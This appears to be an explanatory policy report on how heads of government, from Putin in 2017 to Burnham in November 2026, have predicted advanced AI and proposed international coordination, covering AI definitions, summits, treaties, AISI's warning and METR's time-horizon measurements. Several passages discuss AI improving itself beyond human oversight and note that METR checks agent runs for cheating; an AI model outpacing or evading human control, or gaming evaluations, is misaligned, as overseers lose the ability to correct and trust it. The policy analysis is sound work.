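# Government leaders' predictions about advanced AI and their proposals for international coordination

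## Background: the leaders, the technology and the forums

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of Parliament that AI was at a tipping point and might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways people could not be sure of controlling. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham wants governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

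Since at least 1950, researchers have discussed how intelligent machines might affect society (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, *From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Heads of government took up the subject much later. The British prime minister at the time, Rishi Sunak, did so in 2023, when he met the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". The US president, Donald Trump, has not drawn the same conclusion as Burnham. He wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. ABC News reported his remark alongside Burnham's warning in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

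### Who counts as a leader

In this report, a leader is a head of government or someone with equivalent executive power. The British prime minister and the German chancellor qualify, as does the US president, who is also head of state. The definition excludes ceremonial heads of state, even those who have spoken about AI, as King Charles III did in a video message to an AI summit in 2023.

China's case is less clear. Its head of government is the premier, who runs the State Council, the Chinese cabinet. Xi Jinping is the head of state, an office with little power of its own. His authority comes from leading the Communist Party, which sets the policy that the State Council carries out, and from chairing the commission that commands the armed forces. Xi counts as a government leader because he holds executive power in practice. The premier also counts, as head of government, but a proposal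 from the premier carries less weight than one from Xi.

The president of the European Commission leads the executive of the European Union, not a national government. The Commission proposes EU laws and enforces many of them, and its president attends the G7 and the G20 alongside national leaders. The president cannot alone commit the EU to a treaty, because the governments of the member states have to authorise the talks and approve the result.

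Ministers, company chiefs and the secretary-general of the United Nations are not leaders under this report's definition. Their views matter here mostly as evidence about the technology, or about what a leader is likely to do next.

### The terms for advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. Genewein and colleagues use the term for AI that performs about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks, and it has that meaning below. Forecasts vary greatly with the wording. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", which sound like nearly the same event to a lay reader.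 A leader's predicted date is therefore hard to interpret without knowing exactly what the leader expects to happen by then.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. This definition excludes programs such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person but does nothing else.

Vaccine development illustrates the large gap between AGI and superintelligence. If a health ministry wanted a vaccine against a new virus, an AGI could fill a post on the project, reading papers and keeping trial records about as well as an ordinary member of staff. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. For a team of 20,000 experts, that would mean doing 200,000 years of skilled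 work in one year. This standard is higher than most people have in mind, and a system that only equalled the experts in every field would not meet it. The gap may be easier to cross than the example suggests, because software can be copied perfectly. A ministry with one AGI can run as many copies as its computers will hold, and Genewein and colleagues count large groups of cooperating AIs among the possible routes to superintelligence.

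The Trump administration officially calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, so an American official who uses the term may mean an ordinary chatbot. The US counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models and advises the prime minister on their risks, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Transformative AI is defined by its effect, not by its abilities. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined it as AI that brings about a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Definitions now commonly use only the industrial revolution as the comparison. AI could have such an effect without being general. Karnofsky's examples include systems that speed up a few important sciences and systems that make surveillance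 far less laborious. A superintelligence that its developer kept inside a laboratory, on the other hand, would not yet be transformative.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it spreads into everyday use, and when it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the old delays may be a poor guide. Fears about control apply mainly to the first stage, since a dangerous system can do harm before anyone sells it, while fears about jobs can be assessed later, using evidence from the labour market.

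Burnham's tipping point is recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work. The worry is that progress could accelerate, because better AI would speed up the research that produces better AI. Experiments would still take time, chips and electricity, and Genewein and colleagues think nobody yet knows how much those limits would slow progress.

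It is hard to say where recursive self-improvement begins. OpenAI described a model it released in February 2026 as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself", but people still directed the work. Sarma and colleagues reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI that does all or nearly all of the research and development. People would do less and less of the work over a long transition from today's practice to that stage, with no obvious point at which a government should issue a warning.

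A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model can lose that status without changing, as more capable ones appear. The British government has used a relative definition like this, which *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) adopts. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also avoids setting a numerical threshold. Leaving the threshold open is sensible for research but inconvenient for law, because a developer needs to know in advance whether a rule applies.

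Compute, the processing power that developers use to train or run AI models, is the obvious candidate for a fixed threshold. It can be counted in arithmetic operations or, more roughly, in chips. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that such inputs are easier to observe than abilities, but consider them crude thresholds because the same amount of compute can produce models of quite different ability, developers can deliberately stay just under a limit, and the true figures are often trade secrets.

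### AI in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 AI was producing work that few human teams could match. In one example from Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, AI constructed a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", or grow without limit, in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. In another, AI moved Bun, a software project of some 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In a third, OpenAI's AI, working on its own, found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that would let an ordinary user gain wider control of a machine, confirmed them and drafted the repairs. Such work is still expensive, but the cost of repeating it is falling quickly. Genewein and colleagues do not yet consider current models general enough to be AGI, as they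 are above human level at many things but oddly weak at others.

American companies lead in advanced AI. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026, Dan Wang put Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other US labs six to nine months ahead of their Chinese rivals, and estimated that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, likewise wrote that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months, and cited export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

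*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, makes the gap look much smaller. It reports a performance difference of around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Both estimates could be right, because scores bunch together as models near the top of a test, so a lag of half a year may show up as a few points. The lag in months is probably more useful to a president considering whether to slow down, since it gives a rough idea of how soon the rival would catch up.

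Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong ones in China. If that is right, Beijing would have to hold many more companies to an agreement than Washington would. Most other governments have no frontier developer under their own law, so they would be negotiating largely about other countries' companies. These governments include the middle powers, states such as Australia and Singapore that have diplomatic influence but no leading position in frontier AI.

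### Where leaders meet

For AI, the most important fact about a forum is whether the United States and China both belong to it. The G7 includes the United States but not China. Its other members are Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and the European Union also takes part. Rich democracies can use the G7 to align their policies.

The G20's members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It has no permanent secretariat, so the country that holds the yearly presidency has a lot of influence over the agenda. The United States holds the presidency in 2026, with a summit in Miami in December, and Britain holds it in 2027, with a summit in November.

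Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) has 21 members around the Pacific, including the United States and China. They call themselves economies rather than states because Hong Kong and Taiwan take part. Their commitments to one another are voluntary.

Nearly every state belongs to the United Nations. Its General Assembly can pass recommendations on AI by majority vote. Its Security Council can make decisions that bind all members, but any of the council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto them.

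The AI summits have no charter or fixed membership, and each host decides whom to invite and largely what to discuss. Sunak held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and used it to announce the body that is now AISI. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi have hosted later ones.

### Dialogue, declaration and treaty

Leaders who call for "agreement" on AI can mean very different things, and the differences lie in what a state must do afterwards.

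A dialogue is a series of talks that states are obliged, at most, to attend. A government that stops attending breaks no law. The value of a dialogue comes from what each side learns about the other, and may be considerable when the two are rivals.

A political declaration, such as the Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 summit, is a text that governments endorse publicly. If a state does not act on a declaration it endorsed, other governments can embarrass it by quoting the commitment, but they have no legal claim against it. Declarations do not need a parliamentary vote, so leaders can agree on one within days and abandon it as quickly.

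A treaty creates obligations in international law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies most of the rules, requires states to carry out their treaties in good faith and bars them from using domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. Many treaties bind a state only once it has ratified them, even if it has already signed. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, but presidents also conclude many binding agreements without such a vote.

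Even a binding treaty may be weak. There is no world police force to enforce it, and if one party seriously breaches it, the others may only be able to suspend the treaty or leave it. Many treaties also let a party withdraw after giving notice. In 2019, the United States left the treaty that had banned American and Russian intermediate-range missiles, six months after announcing its withdrawal.

An agreement called a compact may or may not be legally binding. The UN's 2018 Global Compact on migration is non-binding by its own terms, while the Compacts of Free Association between the United States and three Pacific island states are binding. A Manchester Compact could be either, but it would more likely be a political declaration, since G20 summits normally end in those. In that case, a government could sign it in November 2027 and change nothing without breaching any law.

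Darren Jones, a former British minister, has gone further, calling for a multinational treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence" in a letter quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The treaty's drafters would have to define superintelligence in terms that an inspector could apply to a real system, preferably before the system was finished. The comparison with tens of thousands of experts does not help, because nobody can run it as a test, and Genewein and colleagues describe measuring general intelligence above the human level as an unsolved problem.

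## What government leaders have predicted about AI

In a prediction, the speaker claims that something will happen, so evidence can later prove the claim wrong. Much of what leaders say about the future of AI is not a prediction in this sense. "AI must remain under human control" is a demand, "we will keep people in control" is a promise, and a plan to lead the world by 2030 is a target. A government can fail to meet any of these without having made a false prediction.

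### Four kinds of statement

People can judge a dated forecast once the date passes, provided that they can agree on whether the event happened. For example, Ursula von der Leyen forecast in 2025 that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. Forecasts with probabilities, which leaders almost never give, are harder to judge because someone who gives events a 70 per cent chance should expect to be wrong three times in ten.

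A prediction without a date can come true but is very hard to refute. If a leader says that AI will transform the economy and it hasn't by 2040, the leader can reply that the change is still coming. Only evidence that the change can never happen would refute the prediction. A claim that AI "could" escape human control is weaker still, because it is false only if escape is impossible. A long stall in AI progress would still make many claims of both kinds less believable.

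A conditional warning predicts what will happen under a certain condition, usually that governments and companies carry on as they are. If the harm never comes, the warning was wrong if they carried on, but it may have been right if they changed course, and may even be the reason they did. Anyone whose warning doesn't come true can therefore claim that the course changed, so a fair test requires them to say in advance what would count as a change.

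In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Donald Trump compared people who warn about AI with those who had said "we'll all be dead in 12 years because of global warming", and observed that nobody was dead (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, Axios). The 12 years probably go back to a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject. The panel wrote that keeping warming to 1.5 degrees would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 per cent from their 2010 level by 2030. Trump seems to have mistaken this conditional warning for a dated forecast. The 2030 deadline was for cutting emissions, and it has not yet passed.

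The last kind of prediction is about who will gain power from AI. It would be wrong if a country held a clear lead in AI for a long time and gained little influence from it. A prediction about power can also include a date or a condition, so some statements belong to two kinds. It is still a separate kind because the evidence for it comes mostly from what states achieve with AI, and much less from what AI systems can do in a laboratory.

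### Claims about power

Vladimir Putin made the most famous of these predictions on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, at a lesson in Yaroslavl that schools across the country watched by video link. He called AI the future of all humankind and mentioned threats that were hard to foresee. Then, in the usual translation, he said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." He went on to say, in remarks that most retellings omit, that it would be undesirable for anyone to gain a monopoly, and that if Russia led in AI it would share its knowledge, as it does with nuclear technology.

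Nine years later, Putin's 2017 claim that the leader in AI will rule the world looks doubtful if taken literally. The United States has led in AI throughout, yet in September 2026 its president was still bargaining with Xi Jinping over trade and military communications. This is weak evidence against the claim, though. The United States was already the most powerful country in 2017, so it is hard to tell from its position now how much power AI has added. Its lead over China, by one estimate six to nine months, may also be much smaller than the one Putin had in mind. He did not say how large a lead would be enough, so whenever the leading country fails to rule the world, a defender can say that it is not yet far enough ahead. A fairer test would be a weak country that took a long lead in AI, since Putin would be wrong if that country stayed weak.

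Emmanuel Macron made a milder claim about power in a March 2018 interview with Wired. He argued that a society must take an active part in AI if it wants to keep its own choices about matters such as privacy. His claim would be false if countries that buy their AI from abroad can still make their own rules for it. The EU's 2024 AI law, which applies to American companies that sell in Europe, is some evidence that they can, at least when the buyer is a large market.

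The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, touched on the same fear at Davos in January 2026. He said Canada was working with other democracies so that it would not have to "choose between hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the great powers and the companies with the largest data centres. He was making a claim about power and warning of what might happen to countries that do not cooperate. He did not predict how the technology itself would develop.

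China's cabinet published a national AI plan in July 2017, six weeks before Putin spoke, that aimed to make China a world centre of AI innovation by 2030. This is a target, although people sometimes cite it as a prediction because it includes a date. Someone could have supported the plan while expecting it to fail.

### Predictions without a date

Boris Johnson devoted most of his speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2019 to technology. In its best-known passage, he jokingly asked whether AI would mean helpful robots that care for an ageing population or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race", but he predicted neither. His predictions were about connected devices. He said that voice connectivity would be in every room and almost every object, and that fridges would beep for more cheese. Many fridges still don't do this in 2026, but he gave no date,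 so his predictions could still come true.

The serious part of the speech was about surveillance. Johnson described digital authoritarianism as "an emerging reality", a claim about the present that his listeners could have checked in 2019 by looking at how governments were using cameras and personal data.

Benjamin Netanyahu came closer to a forecast in his September 2023 speech to the General Assembly. He said that humanity had taken centuries to adapt to the agricultural revolution and decades to adapt to the industrial one, and might have only a few years to adapt to AI. He feared job losses and AI-driven wars. His timeline is rough, but it will have been wrong if AI's main effects on work and war arrive slowly over the 2030s and 2040s, although he said only "might". He also raised the possibility that self-taught machines would "eventually" control people, but gave no more specific timing.

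Rishi Sunak spoke at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit. He made several claims of different strength, which people who quote the speech often run together. He said he believed AI would bring a transformation as far-reaching as the industrial revolution, but gave no date. He then gave a conditional warning, beginning "Get this wrong", that the consequences might include easier access to chemical and biological weapons. Finally, he said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could completely lose control of AI through what people sometimes call "super intelligence".

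Sunak added that people did not need to lose sleep over that last risk, loss of control, "right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen. He gave no other guidance on its timing. His statement was about October 2023, and AI did not escape human control then or soon afterwards. Burnham's warning three years later does not prove Sunak wrong, because Sunak offered no view on 2026.

Not all leaders at the Bletchley summit made predictions. Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister, took part by video. According to Singapore's economic development agency (EDB, 2023), he described the present, saying that AI was developing rapidly and "raising deep ethical questions", and gave the decisions made by self-driving cars as his example.

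Narendra Modi has been unusually definite about jobs. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he said history had shown that "work does not disappear due to technology" but changes in nature. This is mostly true of the past. His prediction about AI has no date, but a lasting fall in total employment in countries that adopted AI widely, with no other good explanation, would be strong evidence against it. A few bad years would not be enough, because the move from farms to factories took generations.

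### Burnham's warning of November 2026

Andy Burnham's statements on 30 November 2026 include every kind of claim except one about power. He made them to the Liaison Committee, whose members chair the other committees of the House of Commons and question the prime minister a few times a year. The MP Liam Byrne asked how the government would respond to companies that had begun using AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". Byrne (2026) published a transcript the same day in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

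Burnham's answer deserves a closer reading than a press conference remark because he had prepared for the question. He told the committee that he had taken considerable advice and that these were not "off-the-cuff comments". AISI had written to him the day before, and on the Saturday he had spoken to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind.

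The central prediction is worded more cautiously in some versions than in others. The Prime Minister's Office hedged three times in its summary, saying that it looks like we could be approaching a moment when AI development "could involve little or no human at all". The statement it released in Burnham's name says without hedging that the world is "approaching a dangerous tipping point". In the committee room, Burnham said it would appear that the prospect of AI building more capable AI without people "has come a lot closer in recent months".

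The committee-room version of Burnham's claim, that self-building AI has come closer, is the easiest to test. It depends partly on whether AI did a larger share of the research in November than in the spring, and the companies have records that would help to answer that. If AI's share had not grown, Burnham would already be wrong. The claim about the tipping point is harder to check. *Burnham: AI is nearing a ‘dangerous tipping point’* (Self, 2026) reports that AISI cautioned in a letter that clear evidence of recursive self-improvement may appear only once the process has begun. A year without visible signs would therefore do little to refute the claim.

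The press release also says frontier models are advancing "much faster than anyone expected". This is probably too strong, since a few forecasters had said in 2025 that AI might automate its own research by 2027.

Burnham read his conditional warning aloud from AISI's letter. The institute believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that "on the current course" AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them. A Reuters report, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), quotes Burnham as saying that "Capabilities may advance faster than our ability to oversee and control them". This is nearly the same as the institute's sentence, but it leaves out the condition and the stated uncertainty. A reader who saw only that version would take it for a plain prediction, and might count it as a false alarm if governments acted and the danger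 passed.

The only statement with a date was about benefits. Burnham predicted that AI would bring "huge societal gains", in productivity among other areas, "in the next decade". If he meant the next ten years, that period ends in late 2036; if he meant the 2030s, it ends three years later. The date is of little use, however, because he did not say what would count as a huge gain. A new class of antibiotics would probably qualify, but it is unclear whether a two-year rise in average productivity growth would.

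He did imply a timetable for the danger. Reuters reported that he thought waiting for the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too slow. He may have meant that AI could build itself before then, or only that preparations take a long time and should start now. The second is a much weaker claim, and it is similar to what he told the committee, that "the decisive decisions will need to be taken" in this period.

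### Leaders who have predicted little

Lists of leaders who foresee a loss of control often include Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, alongside Burnham. In his best-known sentence, from a social media post of 22 September 2026, he wrote that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). A month earlier, at the National Day Rally, the prime minister's main policy speech of the year, he said, "We will always ensure that people remain in control," according to gov.sg's *NDR 2026* (2026). He could make this demand and this promise whether he thought loss of control very likely or nearly impossible. They suggest that he takes the risk seriously, since few people demand protection from something they think cannot happen, but he gave no estimate of how likely it is or when it might come.

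Wong's predictions are cautious. In June 2026 he said of jobs that "No one knows" what will happen, but that "there will be disruption", according to The Online Citizen's *Wong positions Singapore as AI application hub as global order fractures* (2026). His prediction of disruption is undated and safe, because some disruption has followed nearly every important technology. CNA's *‘No boom is forever’* (2026) reports that in October he told a business conference that no boom lasts for ever and that Singapore should seize its chance in AI before a correction. That prediction concerns investment, and the technology could keep improving even if AI companies' shares crashed, much as internet use kept growing after the crash of 2000.

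Wong made his most testable forecast in June, when he called an agreement between the United States and China on governing AI "a tall order" in the near term. Three months later the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Wong was probably still right, since a channel for warning each other falls well short of common rules, but he didn't say which agreements would count, so this is uncertain.

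China's leaders have warned about AI without predicting specific events. Premier Li Qiang said in July 2025 that countries must weigh AI development against security risks and urgently need a global consensus, as The Star's *Human control in AI race* (2025) reported. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought both unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. The lack of predictions does not show that they expect little from AI, because Chinese leaders' speeches tend to follow agreed party language, which leaves little room for personal guesses, and any forecasts officials give Xi in private are not published.

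Spanish prime minister Pedro Sánchez has focused on the harm technology companies do now. His speech at Davos in January 2025, for instance, was about the owners of social networks and their platforms' effect on democracy. He seems to have made no testable prediction about advanced AI.

### "Super intelligence" as a name

In the same UN speech of September 2026, Trump announced that all United States documents would call AI "super intelligence". He said the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake and it is not fake". He had already polled users of his social network, Truth Social, several times about a new name, and Walker notes that "superior intelligence" won at least one poll.

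Xi's state visit to Washington began that week, and Trump raised the name with him. On 25 September Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera report. A day later the White House said that the two presidents had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS News attributes the news of the incident channel to both governments but the agreement on the name only to the White House, so the evidence that Xi accepted it is fairly thin. Translation is also a problem. The usual Chinese term for AI, *rengong zhineng*, means roughly "human-made intelligence", and the obvious Chinese for "super intelligence", *chaoji zhineng*, already refers to superintelligence.

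The new name, "super intelligence," is not a forecast. If AI progress stopped tomorrow, American officials could keep using the name without Trump having been wrong about anything. At most, it could imply that today's AI is already superintelligent, which would be false, but Trump probably did not mean that. The reason he gave was how the old name sounds, and Walker found it unclear whether he meant to invoke the existing concept of superintelligence.

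The word "super" in the name shows some optimism, but Trump made an explicit prediction in the same speech, saying that AI "will be bigger than the industrial revolution". By the usual definition, that is a prediction of transformative AI, though he gave no date. Sunak had made nearly the same prediction in 2023. The two men drew opposite conclusions from it, since Sunak went on to discuss the dangers, while Trump said he would encourage AI and not "rein it in".

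The renaming has made official statements harder to interpret. In writing, a space and a capital letter can separate the two meanings, but "super intelligence" and "superintelligence" sound the same in speech, so reporters have to decide which one the speaker meant. On 25 September the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said advanced chips are how America stays ahead "in the race for superintelligence, or AI". Greer may have been using the new name and then explaining it, or he may have been describing a race to build machines that far surpass people, which would be a striking admission from a government.

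The ambiguity could matter in a negotiation. Darren Jones's proposed treaty on the safe development of superintelligence would cover a small number of future systems under the ordinary meaning of the word, but every chatbot and spam filter under the American one. An American delegate could reject the treaty as far too broad, or accept it and later claim to have agreed only to something general about AI. The change also makes the number of times the word appears in government documents a less reliable measure of official concern, because the count for the United States will have jumped after September 2026 whether or not officials' views changed.

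### What changed between 2017 and 2026

| Leader and date | Timing | Feared harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, September 2017 | None | One country gains a monopoly on AI | The leading country shares what it knows |
| Johnson, September 2019 | Surveillance already emerging; the rest undated | Surveillance and authoritarian rule | Common principles for new technology |
| Sunak, October 2023 | Loss of control not a worry "right now" | Weapons, crime and, in an extreme case, loss of control | Joint study of the risks, with no rush to regulate |
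| Wong, September and October 2026 | None | Loss of human control; serious incidents | A global body to audit AI; shared incident reports |
| Burnham, November 2026 | "A lot closer in recent months" | AI that improves itself beyond human control | A G20 compact with outside checks on developers |

Five leaders from three countries are a small sample, and their predictions may differ because of temperament or audience. Putin, for example, was answering students, while Burnham was answering senior MPs. The fairest comparison is among the three British prime ministers, who held the same office over seven years. Johnson joked about a machine takeover, Sunak thought it a real but remote possibility, and Burnham made it his main subject.

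The obvious explanation for the shift in tone is that AI improved enormously in those years, but some of the shift may also reflect a change in the advice prime ministers received. Johnson had no government body whose job was to test frontier models for danger, while Burnham had one that had written to him the day before. A prime minister with such a body will hear more about danger than one without it, even if the danger is the same.

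Leaders' proposals have become more specific. Johnson wanted principles, while Wong proposed an independent body that would audit AI systems and tighten its requirements over time (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*). At an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland on 28 October, Wong also proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, arguing that lessons from serious failures should not stay within one country or company (AsiaOne, 2026, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*). Governments can budget for and staff proposals like these and later check whether they were carried out, which was hardly possible with Johnson's principles.

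Trump's UN speech did not follow this trend and was closer to Putin's 2017 remarks than to Burnham's. He presented AI as a race that the United States must win against China, and dismissed international supervision as a "globalist scheme" (The New Indian Express, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). The fear that a rival will develop advanced AI first has persisted alongside the newer fear that nobody will control it.

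The two fears call for nearly opposite remedies. Spreading the technology, as Putin offered to do, helps prevent one country from having a monopoly, but it also gives more people access to dangerous systems, which raises the risk of misuse or loss of control. One of Burnham's four guardrails is to keep AI away from "bad actors". A leader who has both fears, as many probably do, has to decide which is worse before saying whether a rival should receive the most capable models.

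## How well founded the predictions are

Burnham has been unusually open about where his warning came from, so it is possible to check how well his sources support it.

### The letter from AISI

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 29 November, and Burnham's office published it the next day. They argued that AI's abilities are growing fast, and that companies are giving AI more and more of the work of building the next models, which could speed up that growth. They also argued that existing safety methods may not be good enough for those models. These points led them to the "highly uncertain" warning that Burnham read to the committee.

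The predictions about AI's abilities have the strongest evidence. AISI tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete by itself. According to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, that length had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still. Doubling every eight months multiplies the length by 2.8 in a year, while doubling every five months multiplies it by 5.3. These figures cover hacking and related skills, and AI's other abilities may be growing at different rates.

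The *Technical primer*, a separate paper that the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the same day, describes how AI agents do research work. They write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI is uncertain how far this automation will go, and sees reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

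The directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). That evidence would be missing if the techniques were going to fail, but also if they were going to work and nobody could yet test them on models that don't exist. How much this should worry a government depends on whether developers have to show that their systems are safe or the government has to show that they are harmful. A medicines regulator would refuse to approve a drug without reliable evidence that it was safe, whereas a minister who wanted to ban a product already on sale would normally need some evidence of harm.

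Burnham also told the committee that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that AI had probably helped the attackers who forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline. If he is right, this is a serious problem, but it involves people misusing AI that does what they ask, so it provides little evidence about whether AI will escape control. Part of the increase may also come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI.

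What AISI can find out is also limited. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on companies' goodwill. According to AJ Bell, the Financial Times has reported that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute. The models most relevant to self-improvement are the ones companies use internally, and AISI may never have tested some of them.

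### What company leaders know, and what they stand to gain

Burnham asked Amodei and Hassabis what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were about the pace, and what governments should do. The Prime Minister's Office published the questions but not the answers. It said Burnham would soon speak to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The same three men's surprise at the pace of AI had impressed Sunak in 2023.

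People at AI companies are worth asking because they have seen models that nobody outside their companies has used, and they know how much of the research AI now does. Outsiders find this very hard to check. Anthropic allowed METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, an unusually close look at the company in October 2026. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

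According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of those conclusions, AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks this could lead to full self-improvement in less than a year (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). On the central estimate, AI's contribution would have raised the earlier pace by at least half. At the bottom of the range, the increase could be as little as 15 per cent, which would be much less alarming.

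Company insiders tend to use more striking numbers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October that "the singularity is here", meaning the point at which AI starts to make all of science move faster. As part of his evidence, Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 477* that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. This is compatible with METR's factor of two, because research also depends on chips, experiments and good ideas, which can limit progress even when code output rises tenfold.

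These people sell AI, which is an obvious reason to doubt their predictions. Claiming that the product will soon transform the world attracts investors, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public only nine days before Amodei spoke to Burnham. Strict rules might also hurt small competitors more than large companies with big legal departments. But warning that their product may be impossible to control also carries risks for them, since it invites regulation, frightens some customers and could be quoted in court. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic are working to build the self-improving AI they warn about. That may be hypocrisy, but it is also consistent with a sincere belief that a less careful rival would otherwise build it first.

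Motive alone is therefore not enough to judge company leaders' claims. A prime minister can reasonably give more weight to their reports about the present than to their predictions. An evaluator with enough access could check those reports, and company leaders have less of an advantage over everyone else in predicting the future.

### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known public evidence on the pace of AI is METR's "time horizon", which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. This measure is easy to misread.

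METR uses tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then tries each task, normally six times, and staff check the runs for cheating.

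The last step is to fit a curve to the results. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and b controls how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, and h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. Higher reliability means shorter tasks. If b were 1, for example, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of just under seven hours.

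A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also does not mean that AI can replace an employee for 27 hours, because METR's human testers start each task without prior context, like a new hire, and someone who already knew the project would need less time. A thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks, not as one long task.

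The November 2026 update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The trend has become steeper. In January, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196 days, or a little over six months, for the whole period since 2019. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025. METR needed the new tasks because it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the old ones.

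### Extending the trend to a month of work

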